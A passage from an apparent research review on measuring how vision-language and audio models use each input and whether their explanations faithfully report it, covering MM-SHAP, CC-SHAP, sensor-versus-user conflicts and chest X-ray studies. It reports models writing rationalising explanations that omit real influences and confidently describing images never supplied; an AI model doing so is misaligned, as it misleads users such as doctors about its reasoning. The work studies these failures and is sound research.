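| mPLUG-Owl3 (August 2024) | 15 | 17 | 17 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

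The image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer in every model. On the caption tasks, the gap was wider for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations, but this pattern was weak on VQA. The chain-of-thought figures also come mostly from models that reasoned badly. BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA fell from 72% to 31% when it wrote its reasoning first, while mPLUG-Owl3's fell only from 86% to 84%.

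The models were less self-consistent on the caption tasks, where average post-hoc CC-SHAP was between −0.06 and −0.04 for the three older models and 0.12 for the newest, mPLUG-Owl3. mPLUG-Owl3 also had the smallest gap between the two kinds of task and the highest scores on both, so the finding may not hold for current models.

### Why the image counts for more in explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank see an inconsistency here, because the model relies on the image to justify an answer that it hardly needed the image to produce. If so, the explanation is a rationalisation, and a reader who trusts it will overestimate how much the image mattered to the answer.

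An explanation's image share could also be higher simply because explanations of visual answers normally describe what is visible, even if the answer had depended on the image in a sensible way. When one VQA item asked where a horse was, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. The share rose to 36% for its explanation, which mentioned a rider, a buggy, several cars and traffic lights. The question mentions none of those things, so the model had to take them from the picture or guess them. Parcalabescu and Frank's method balances the number of patches and text tokens, so they rule out the greater length of explanations as the cause, which leaves the difference in content.

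An experiment with audio suggests that an input's share depends heavily on the content of the output. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to two models that take audio and text. The audio share for one of them, Qwen-Audio, was 0.23 on multiple-choice questions about music and 0.73 when it was asked to describe the clips instead. This difference is not an inconsistency, since describing a clip requires using the audio.

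A more basic limit of CC-SHAP as a test of modality reports is that it ignores what the explanation claims. Suppose a model writes "I could tell from the picture", but both its answer and that sentence depended on the word "horse" in the question. CC-SHAP would be high, but the report would be false. Now suppose the model writes "the question gave it away, although the picture does show a sidewalk". The report could be true, but the clause about the sidewalk would draw on the image and lower the score. A low score is therefore only a reason to rerun the model without the image.

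### How far to trust the shares

Image shares of 3 to 15% may understate how much these models use the image, because the text contains the question and hiding a few words can make the task unintelligible. Hiding a few image patches usually leaves most of the picture visible. mPLUG-Owl3 answered 86% of the VQA questions correctly with an image share of 15%.

Morais and Fuentes found direct evidence that a model can use an input even when that input's share is small. They examined 13 questions that depended on a single sound, such as a bell. When Qwen-Audio wrote "bell", the positive audio contributions often came from the part of the recording where the bell rang, even though its overall audio share was low. The other model, MU-LLaMA, had audio shares of 0.47 to 0.50, but its accuracy was 0.30 to 0.32, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for Qwen-Audio. Its contributions were also more scattered.

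Masking also adds uncertainty. Morais and Fuentes hid audio by setting short stretches of the recording to zero, and based the number of stretches on the number of text tokens. For a 10-second clip and 100 tokens, each stretch lasts about a tenth of a second, which may be too short to contain a recognisable sound. Silence can also carry meaning in music, so it may not be a neutral replacement for the hidden audio. Methods that exactly decompose a token's score inside the model don't need masks.

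Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying check of MM-SHAP in *Which Modality Decides?*. They trained a classifier on pictures of coloured digits paired with text records, where only the picture determined the correct label. The classifier reached 95.4% accuracy, so it must have relied on the picture. MM-SHAP nevertheless gave text 55% of the credit on average, and ranked the picture first for only 28% of inputs. On a matching classifier that relied on text, it ranked text first for 97% of inputs.

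This suggests that MM-SHAP can be biased towards text, which weakens the claim that the older VLMs were as text-centred as their shares imply. The comparison between answers and explanations is somewhat safer, because a constant bias would affect both. However, Hasić and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a classifier with a fixed set of labels differs from a model that writes sentences.

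Other studies have measured newer models' answers in different ways. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) examined models that accept video, audio and text. Even on questions designed to require both sight and sound, most of the information behind the models' decisions came from one stream alone, usually video. Synergy, the information available only by combining streams, was small. Hasić and colleagues measured Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photo and a written description. The average image share fell from 41.8% with the shortest descriptions to 16.1% with the longest, while the text share rose from 29.8% to 52.7%. Interaction between the two accounted for the rest. Longer descriptions presumably make the photo less necessary. Neither study measured explanations, so they don't show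 whether the gap that Parcalabescu and Frank found persists.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

In their 2023 paper, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which edit the input or the reasoning and compare outputs, measure only self-consistency. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could compute its answer and its explanation differently, perhaps with different parameters, and still produce outputs that agree. Consistent outputs could also hide deceptive reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank don't regard CC-SHAP as a test of faithfulness either, but they consider it a small step closer because it traces how much each input token contributed.

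Their evidence is that eight existing tests and CC-SHAP disagreed when run on 11 text-only models. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, got 100% on some tests and 0% on others. Edits to the input hardly changed its output, so it passed the tests that penalise a changed answer and failed the ones that require a change.

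That disagreement shows that the tests are not interchangeable, but some may still be relevant to faithfulness. A model can resist a user's suggestion without depending on its written reasoning, or vice versa.

The objection is also weaker against some reports than others. Javadov and colleagues collected sufficiency claims, such as a model's statement that the plot alone would have produced its answer. This claim is about outputs, so rerunning the model with only the plot tests it directly. A model may instead write that it weighed the poster against the plot, which is a claim about a process. A rerun can contradict that claim, for instance by showing that the poster made no difference, but it can't confirm that any weighing took place.

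Parcalabescu and Frank had also noted that no ground truth exists for faithfulness, so researchers can only compare tests with one another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, responded by building cases where the reason for an answer is known. They gave one copy of a text model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

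CC-SHAP did little better than guessing. For post-hoc explanations, it rated the faithful one higher in 47 to 56% of cases on three of the four tasks, across two models. On the fourth task, which used analogies, it scored 35% with one model and 90% with the other, but those results are weak evidence because the planted facts often did not take effect. No metric beat chance on every task with both models.

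Some of the other scores understate how well the tests work. A test that inserts words into the prompt scored 0% throughout. It returns only a pass or a fail, so both explanations usually get the same result, and the scoring counts a tie as a miss. Graded versions of such tests scored far higher. Grading raised the score of a test that replaces the chain of thought with filler from 0.8% to 82.4% on fact-checking with one model. CC-SHAP is already graded, so ties can't explain its weak results.

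These experiments used text-only models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and explanations that the researchers had largely constructed themselves. The same approach could work for modality reports. With the picture-only and text-only classifiers of Hasić and colleagues, researchers can already check measured modality shares against known answers. They could check reports the same way with a model that wrote explanations and whose dependence on each modality was known.

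### When one input covers for another

Redundancy also makes it harder to evaluate attribution maps, which score each patch or word by its importance to an answer. A deletion test hides the highest-ranked patches first, while an insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals those patches first. If the map is good, the model's confidence should drop quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

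Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, show how the deletion and insertion tests both fail when the text alone is enough to answer the question. The redundant Wyoming question names the state, so hiding the highlighted state in the image leaves the model's confidence at 0.85. The deletion test then gives even a perfect map the worst possible score. In the insertion test, confidence starts at 0.85 and stays there, so every map gets the same top score, including a random one.

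Researchers ranked attribution methods twice, once by hiding and revealing image patches and once by doing the same with words. The two rankings were unrelated overall (a rank correlation of −0.06). On MMStar, a benchmark that requires using image and text together, the correlation was 0.50, but they ranked so few methods that even this could be chance.

One of Ky and colleagues' illustrations is less convincing. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they treat a box that a person drew around the racket as a perfect map. Hiding the boxed area barely changes the model's confidence, which they count as a failure of the test. But the box marks where a person would look. If the model ignored the racket and guessed from the question, its confidence would also barely change, and the test would correctly reject the box as an account of the model's reasons.

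Agarwal proposes that explanations of multimodal models should capture what he calls Granger-style modality influence, named after a statistical test of whether one series of data helps to predict another. The auditor removes one input and observes how the explanation for a different input changes. For example, the auditor could remove the clinical notes that accompany an X-ray and check whether the heat map on the X-ray changes. If it does, the notes were affecting which parts of the image seemed to matter, and two separate maps would not have shown this. Agarwal's Δ tracks the model's output, but this method compares one explanation with another. That is a weakness, because a heat map could change even if it never reflected the model's reasons.

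Ky and colleagues respond to the problem with a metric called Synergistic Faithfulness, which applies the interaction formula to parts of the inputs. Let f be the model's confidence and k the proportion of top-ranked patches and words that the test hides or reveals:

S_del(k) = f(both cut) − f(image cut) − f(text cut) + f(nothing cut)

S_ins(k) = f(both parts shown) − f(image part only) − f(text part only) + f(nothing shown)

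F_syn = ½ [average of S_del over k + average of S_ins over k]

On 200 examples, this metric ranked maps similarly to a direct calculation of the Shapley interaction index (a correlation of 0.92) and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. The direct calculation was also simplified, since it grouped patches and words to limit the number of combinations.

Ky and colleagues then scored eight attribution methods on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best method, AttnLRP, averaged 0.102, while a random map averaged 0.073. Two methods designed for VLMs scored only 0.081, and the researchers suspect that these mostly detect prominent objects. The differences between methods are statistically reliable but small, since a random map gets about 70% of the best score.

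On this metric, a correct map can score below a random one when the question is redundant. In the Wyoming example, a map that ranks the relevant parts of both inputs first quickly reaches +0.60 on both S_del and S_ins for the synergistic version. For the redundant version it quickly reaches −0.60, while a random map stays nearer to zero for longer. Ky and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing three benchmarks that discourage answering from text alone, though they acknowledge that one still allows it. A high score is good evidence that a map found parts that work together, but a low score may only reflect a redundant question.

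Synergistic Faithfulness also requires a ranking of patches and words. A sentence such as "the opacity in the right lung decided it" would first have to be converted into a ranking, and the result would depend on how that was done.

### Replacing blanks with realistic edits

Most of these methods compare an input with a blank, and a model may treat a blank in odd ways. Hasić and colleagues use edited inputs instead, in a method called Counterfactual Modality Attribution. One generative model proposes changes to the image and another proposes changes to the text. A search keeps small edits that together make the classifier give a different answer. The edited pair then takes the place of "neither" in the Shapley calculation, and the method restores the original image, the original text or both:

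Φ_image = v(image restored) − v(edited pair)

Φ_text = v(text restored) − v(edited pair)

Φ_interaction = v(both restored) − v(image restored) − v(text restored) + v(edited pair)

Here v is the log-odds of the original answer, log[p/(1 − p)]. A Shapley value would give each input its own Φ plus half the interaction. Keeping the three terms separate preserves the information missing from the equal Shapley values in the Wyoming table.

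The method ranked the right modality first for every test input on the picture-only and text-only classifiers. It also did well on a classifier that Hasić and colleagues trained to take a shortcut, using chest X-ray studies in which a hospital marker on the image signalled an abnormal result. On ordinary cases, text received 71.7% of the attribution. When the classifier followed the marker, the image received 77.7%, and removing the marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal. That edit is more useful to an auditor than a percentage because it identifies which part of the image mattered.

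For measuring shares alone, the method has little advantage over InterSHAP. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* introduced InterSHAP to separate each modality's contribution from the interaction between modalities. Like the method, InterSHAP ranked the right modality first every time, and it detected the planted shortcuts almost as well. The shortcut tests were small, with 10 to 15 inputs per group before filtering.

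The method takes moderate effort to run. Each input takes 45 to 71 seconds, and the auditor needs the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The edits may not be medically plausible even when they change the prediction. The percentages also omit the sign of each contribution, so the interaction shares of 28 to 38% in the dermatology cases could reflect redundancy, synergy or conflict.

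Mixing original and edited inputs creates a subtler problem. Suppose the search turns the Wyoming question into an Arizona question with an Arizona map. Restoring only the image pairs a Wyoming map with an Arizona question. If the model follows the question, the method gives the text nearly all the credit, although the map alone would have been enough for the model to answer Cheyenne. When inputs are redundant, the method can therefore measure which input the model follows when the two conflict, and a model's report that either input would have been enough could look false when it is true.

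## Which input wins when sensors and text disagree

The conflicts that complicate Hasić and colleagues' method can also be used to test which input a model follows. An experimenter gives the model two inputs that support different answers and records which answer it picks. In the wristband case, the fast pulse and the note both supported an alarm, so the alarm alone wasn't enough to tell which one the model had used. If the note had read "I'm fine, just watching television", the model would have had to go against either the pulse or the note.

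A faithful report of that decision would have to say that the inputs disagreed and which one the answer followed. If it also explains why the model didn't follow the other input, that explanation has to be correct. "I could not make sense of the pulse readings" and "the pulse looked alarming, but I gave your note more weight" describe very different systems, and an engineer would repair them differently. Most conflict studies record only the answer, often a single letter, so they show what a faithful report would need to contain but not whether a model would write one.

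### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

A model can follow the text because the text is clearer or because it gives text more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two. In one of their examples, the question asks for the colour of the sky, a passage describes it as grey, and a photo shows it as blue. They borrow a formula from research on how people combine sight, sound and touch:

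s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the photo's answer when the model has both inputs, so a positive value favours the passage. The term π₀ is the same log-odds when the model has only the question. The evidence terms e_T and e_V measure how far the passage alone and the photo alone shift the log-odds from π₀. The weights β_T and β_V describe how much each input's evidence counts when the model combines the two inputs.

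Suppose e_T is 4, e_V is −2 and π₀ is 0, and the model weights the passage by 0.6 and the photo by 1. Then s = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, so the model assigns "grey" a probability of about 60% and follows the passage despite a bias towards images.

Barua and colleagues tested the formula on 2,765 conflicts with four open-weight VLMs. They weakened passages by replacing words at random and images by blurring them. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one weakened input, then predicted the models' preferences on new cases with both weakened. The formula accounted for 69 to 86% of the variation. A rule that follows whichever input makes the model more confident accounted for only 45 to 61%, so the models seem to have blended the inputs. A modality report such as "I went by the passage and disregarded the photo" would therefore often be false even when the passage won, because the photo had made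 the model less sure.

With undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images, largely because a passage states its answer while an image has to be interpreted. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, weighted text evidence only about 0.56 to 0.68 times as heavily as image evidence. Qwen3.5-4B still favored the text on real-world scenes, where the text's advantage was greatest, but favored the image on scanned documents. If it had said that it trusts text more than images, that explanation would have matched its answers on the scenes but given the wrong reason for them.

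The formula describes the model's behavior but may not match its internal computation, and it covers only a choice between two given answers. Still, it suggests that in any conflict study, researchers should measure how well the model does with each input alone before calling it biased.

### Motion sensors against the wearer's word

That check matters for the most detailed conflict study of body-worn and home sensors, *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026). The paper describes a smartwatch whose motion signals indicate walking while its wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. Zhang, Qin and Chen call it "authority inversion" when a model systematically picks the user's answer over the correct one supported by the sensors.

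Their benchmark has 252 conflicts from four datasets, each with four answer options:

- Two activity datasets (80 and 64 cases) give 14 summary statistics of body movement as bare numbers, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801".
- A smart-home dataset (48 cases) gives event logs that include room names, so a reader can tell that someone set off the kitchen sensor.
- A health dataset (60 cases) gives labelled readings with a personal baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 95 against a usual 65.

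The often-quoted total of 576 conflicts counts each of the 144 activity cases four times, once per model. The models received the sensor readings as text, without a sensor encoder. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source when a model had both. The activity columns cover the dataset of 80 cases; the other activity dataset gave nearly the same results.

| Model | Activity: sensor | Activity: user | Home: sensor | Home: user | Health: sensor | Health: user | Health: neither |
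| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 90.0 | 10.4 | 83.3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 83.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.3 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.0 | 98.8 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 10.0 | 38.3 |

The models almost never chose the sensor's answer on activity, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Learned agreeableness can't fully explain this, because Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions or please users.

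Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inversion disappears or reverses when the readings are easy to interpret. The health results support this for the two Qwen models. GLM-4-9B stopped following the user, but it chose the sensor's answer only 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than guessing. The health task also differs from the activity task in more ways than format.

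### Two measures of influence inside the model

To explain these choices, Zhang and colleagues examined each model's hidden state, the list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers from which it computes the scores of the answer letters. Adding sensor readings or a user's claim to the prompt shifts this state. Most directions of shift leave the scores of A, B, C and D unchanged, and at most four independent directions affect them. The Context Integration Ratio (CIR) is the proportion of the shift that lies in those directions:

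CIR = length of the part of the shift that affects the answer letters / length of the whole shift

The calculation first discards any change in the overall length of the hidden state, because the model's last step cancels it. If a reading moves the state by 10 units and 0.6 units of that movement lie in the answer directions, the CIR is 0.06. On the activity cases, average CIRs were 0.027 to 0.080 for sensor readings and 0.066 to 0.165 for user claims.

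Zhang and colleagues compare these values with the value for a random shift, which is about √(4/(d − 1)), where d is the number of entries in the hidden state, or 0.031 for 4,096 entries. They conclude that numerical readings don't enter the decision at all. This fits Llama-3.1-8B, whose sensor CIR was 0.027. But the two Qwen models have shorter hidden states, so their random values are 0.040 and 0.044, and their sensor CIRs were higher, at about 0.057 and 0.080. GLM-4-9B's was more than twice its random value. In three of the four models, then, the readings affected the letters somewhat more than chance would predict, though CIR doesn't measure whether they favoured the right letter.

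The second measure, the Authority Alignment Index (AAI), takes direction into account. Let F_s be how far the sensor readings alone push the model towards the sensor's answer and away from the user's, and F_u how far the claim alone pushes it the other way:

AAI = (F_s − F_u) / (|F_s| + |F_u|)

The index runs from −1, where the user's claim dominates, to +1, where the sensor does. If F_s is 1 and F_u is 9, the index is −0.8. Across the 576 activity results, the mean was −0.805.

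An auditor could still misjudge a model from this index, because the final choice depends on two more quantities:

score gap with both inputs = gap with neither + F_s − F_u + interaction

The first is the model's preference between the two letters before it sees any evidence, and the last is the effect that the inputs have only in combination. On the health cases, Qwen3-4B chose the sensor's answer 55% of the time and the user's 15%, even though its AAI of −0.217 suggests that the user's claims dominated.

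### What the 80.2% shows

Zhang and colleagues took decisions that a model had got wrong and added a vector to its hidden state that pointed from the user's answer to the sensor's. This corrected 80.2% of them, while random vectors of the same length corrected none in 802 trials.

They consider this strong causal support for their account, but it supports only part of that account. They built the vector by subtracting the output weights for the user's letter from those for the correct letter, so adding it raises the correct letter's score relative to the user's almost by definition. The result confirms how a hidden state becomes a letter, but not why the sensor readings failed to have the same effect. The vector also can't be used as a repair, because building it requires knowing the correct answer.

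In a more informative companion experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state through which the claim affected the answer. Accuracy on the activity cases rose only to between 4.7 and 30.0%. If the claim had been overriding clear evidence from the readings, accuracy should have risen much further.

Results from sensors alone support this. Without any user claim, the two models with published figures, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, had accuracies between 28.6 and 40.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures appear to cover all 252 cases, including the easily readable health indicators, so accuracy may have been lower on the raw motion statistics, from which few people could tell walking from sitting.

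In Barua and colleagues' terms, the sensor evidence was close to zero, so the claim would win whatever weight the model gave to sensors. "Near-zero trust in sensors" is therefore a misleading description, because a model that can't interpret a reading hasn't judged it unreliable. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, since they call the failure an encoding limitation and not a judgement about credibility. They stress that the sensor was right in every case, but they had generated the readings to be right, and a model that couldn't read the data had no way to know that.

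A faithful report from these models would be something like "I could not interpret the motion data, so I relied on what you told me." A harmful one would be "Your motion data confirm that you are sitting." The models answered with a single letter, so we don't know which they would have written.

The proposed correction, Geometric Authority Calibration, has the same problem. At selected layers, it blends the model's activations with those from a second run that contained only the question, without the user's claim or the sensor readings. At the strong setting that Zhang and colleagues report, most of the blend presumably comes from that second run. Accuracy on the activity cases rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%, but random guessing on 80 four-option questions would usually score about 15–35%, so the corrected models may have been guessing. When the models had only the sensor readings, the correction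 lowered their accuracy to 23.0–29.0%. The correction stopped the models from following the user's claim, but there is little evidence that it made them use the sensor readings.

### Numbers that models can read

Language models can follow numbers over conflicting text when they are able to interpret the numbers. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether the next value of a risk score between 0 and 1 would be above 0.5. The models received 16 successive values of the score and a written summary that supported the opposite prediction. All of them did very well when given only the correct source, so the conflicts measured which source they favored rather than whether they could interpret it.

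Every Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, favoured the numbers. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B relied more on the text and were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. Both studies included a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which followed the user in every case when the numbers were opaque but favoured the numbers when they were plain. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the text in the second study was an impersonal summary rather than a wearer's claim about themselves.

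Models also generally gave more weight to the source that came later in the prompt, and this effect was stronger for text. Zhang and colleagues' description suggests that the user's claim came last in their prompts. If so, its position may explain part of its influence.

Carletti and colleagues also varied how recent and how reliable each source was. Models used timestamps more consistently than explicit signs of unreliability, such as a note that the observations were corrupted or a series with half its values missing. They could also rely too much on an external tool's forecast, even when it contradicted the observations it was based on. A faithful explanation would sometimes have to cite the order of the prompt as a reason, which a model seems unlikely to do unprompted.

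### Chest X-rays with another patient's text

Studies of conflicts between chest X-rays and text include stronger models. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of scans and radiology reports. Half were normal and half showed exactly one of five conditions. The experimenters gave the model an X-ray with accompanying text and asked whether the patient had an abnormality. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

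| Inputs | GPT-5 accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching image and text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Original image, contradictory text | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Original text, contradictory image | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text alone | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Image alone | 0.67 | 0.68 |

GPT-5 gave the answer in the text in 82% of cases when the X-ray showed the opposite. Its accuracy of 0.82 with a contradictory image is therefore not evidence of robustness, because answers were scored against the original patient's diagnosis, which now matched only the text. With contradictory text, its accuracy was 0.18, so it again gave the text's answer in 82% of cases, since an answer in a yes-or-no task that disagrees with the image must agree with the text. Whether the image supported or contradicted the text made almost no difference. The other six models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, with accuracies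 of 0.20 to 0.34 under contradictory text.

Restrepo and colleagues also report a negative flip rate, which measures how often a swap turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

negative flip rate = cases right before the swap and wrong after it / cases right before the swap

The published rate for GPT-5 with contradictory text is 0.619, which is too low for this formula, where the divisor is the number of cases the model first got right. Accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 65% of all cases went from right to wrong, or about 78% of those it first got right. The published rates fit better if the divisor is the total number of cases, as in the same group's earlier paper, though GPT-5's rate is still slightly below the minimum of 0.65. The true rate under this formula was probably close to 80%.

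### Was it reasonable to follow the text?

In MIMIC-CXR, the text may already contain the answer, because software extracted the diagnostic labels from the radiology reports (*CXR-Retrieve*, 2026). Restrepo and colleagues describe their text in one place as the radiology report and in another as the clinical indication and history, which a doctor writes before the scan. A score of 0.83 without the image suggests that the text revealed the diagnosis in most cases.

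If so, following it was sensible. Suppose that GPT-5 is right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image, and that its errors on the two are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the text is right is

0.83 × 0.33 / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

A model with no reason to suspect tampering should therefore follow the text in such cases. The experimenters made the text wrong every time, which helps detect whether a model relies on it but doesn't show that relying on it was a mistake. The same arithmetic explains why adding the image didn't improve on the text's 0.83. If the model always follows the text when the two disagree, the image can never change its answer.

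Another experiment by Restrepo and colleagues suggests that the models don't follow text indiscriminately. The researchers gave the models up to five reports on past examinations, mostly of other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. The reports described normal findings when the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal findings when it was normal. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Weaker models lost more accuracy, and Janus-Pro fell from 0.70 to as low as 0.53.

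Restrepo and colleagues object that the X-ray is the primary evidence, while the report is only someone's interpretation of it and may be wrong. This is a good reason not to use such a model as a second reader, even if its reliance on text is rational. If the model also misreports which modality it used, writing "the radiograph shows an enlarged heart", a doctor may think that the image and the earlier report independently agree, when the model has mostly repeated the report. The models in this experiment had to answer "Yes" or "No", so they wrote no such sentences to check.

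The group's earlier paper, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), found the same dominance of text in weaker models. The group tested six open-weight models on 10,000 MIMIC-CXR scans and 2,000 eye scans for glaucoma, with reports or clinical notes in the prompt. When the text contradicted the scan, Qwen-2 VL's flip rate on the X-rays was above 0.75. The models were also overconfident when the text misled them, so a reader could not have used their confidence to spot the conflict. Some of the records gave no clear diagnosis, so the images could have contributed in those cases, but Restrepo and colleagues did not report them separately.

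### Newer models and text written to mislead

Swapping whole reports can also make the text and image disagree on other details, such as the patient's age or the side of the body. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) had a radiologist rewrite the text to suggest a specific wrong finding while leaving other details unchanged. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 X-rays with 12 possible labels.

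Of the cases that a model had answered correctly from the image alone, misleading text changed the answer to a wrong one in 45.6% when the text was the reason for the scan, 60.9% when it was an earlier report and 78.1% when it was a preliminary note on the current scan. These figures are averages over the ten models. For the three proprietary models, 84 to 89% of the new errors after a misleading note were the exact finding the note suggested.

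Even these models were poor at reading the X-rays. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 got 30.4% right, Gemini 3.5 Flash 28.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 21.2%. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so switching away from a correct answer doesn't always mean abandoning a sound visual judgement. When the note came from the genuine report, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 70.8%. Much as in Restrepo and colleagues' study, the text was usually a better guide than the image unless someone had altered it.

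Lee and colleagues also tried misleading images. An arrow pointing to an irrelevant part of the X-ray disrupted 61.7% of correct answers, but only 16.5% of the new errors matched the intended wrong finding. They describe this as an asymmetry between text and vision, but it may owe as much to explicitness, because an arrow doesn't name a finding the way a note reading "pneumothorax" does. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the misleading images alone would suggest the intended finding.

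GPT-5.5's preference for text depended partly on its instructions. Lee and colleagues reran the 73 cases it had answered correctly with different instructions. Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference, which matches a similar attempt by Restrepo and colleagues. Telling it to prefer the image *when the context disagrees* reduced how often it switched its answer, from 76.7% to 41.1% after misleading notes and from 54.8% to 37.0% after misleading earlier reports. Lee and colleagues did not rerun the genuine notes, so the instruction may also have made the model ignore good information. A report about what the model relied on would therefore need checking under the same instructions the model will have in use.

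In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models an X-ray without a report, so the text offered no diagnosis, and asked whether a named finding was present. They then swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite answer and 22.3% when it had the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B behaved similarly, so these three models did use the image. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to everything, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often after either swap.

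Some of what looks like a preference for text may come from misreading the image. Nearly half the answers stayed the same after the X-ray was swapped for an opposite one, which could mean the image was partly ignored. But a classifier that received only the X-ray also kept about 40% of its correct answers after the swap, so it must have misread many of the replacement scans.

### When the explanation names one input and leaves out another

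Few conflict experiments have also graded the models' explanations. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, did so with simple pictures of polygons. The model had to name a polygon's colour and write a chain of thought. The picture showed the right colour, but a mark on the image, a written hint or both pointed to a wrong one. A language model then judged whether the explanation mentioned each cue. Its judgements matched human labels in 112 of 113 cases.

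Qwen2.5-VL-7B was tested on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. With a misleading mark in the image as the only cue, it chose the wrong colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation mentioned no cue. With an added written hint for the same wrong colour, it chose that colour in 49 scenes, and only six of the explanations mentioned no cue. The explanations therefore seemed more transparent, even though the model made more mistakes.

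Most of the model's explanations mentioned the text. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the written hint, three only the image mark, five both and six neither. The image mark alone had failed to mislead the model in just six of the 50 scenes, so in at least 29 of the 35 cases where the explanation mentioned only the hint, the mark would have been enough to produce the same wrong answer. Those explanations named a real influence but omitted another that could have replaced it. Balasubramanian and colleagues had found the same tendency to leave out image cues. Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that the model may not have perceived the marks as endorsements, and so could hardly have reported them as such.

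Mentioning a cue also doesn't show whether the model followed it. When both cues were present, the newer Qwen3.5-9B mentioned at least one in all 48 explanations, but it followed them in 24 scenes and resisted them in the other 24. A useful modality report would have to state which way an input pushed the answer and whether the answer went that way.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for visual evidence and an acknowledgement of any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned no cue fell from six to zero, but it still chose the wrong colour in 39 scenes. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the same prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%, and 60 of the 62 explanations for wrong answers mentioned neither the mark nor the hint.

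## Explanations of images that were never supplied

An explanation can leave out an input that affected the answer, and it can also describe an input that the model never received. To measure how often models do the latter, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked questions about images without attaching any. Any visual detail in the answer must then be invented, which makes perceptual grounding easy to check. They call it a mirage when a model makes up a whole image and answers as if the user had sent it, whereas in an ordinary hallucination the model might add a bicycle to a real photo.

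### How often models describe a missing image

The test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and circuit diagrams. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and said the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with supporting detail. GPT-5 also served as the judge, reading each answer and deciding whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty:

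mirage rate = 100% − share of answers that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The models flagged the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed that advantage.

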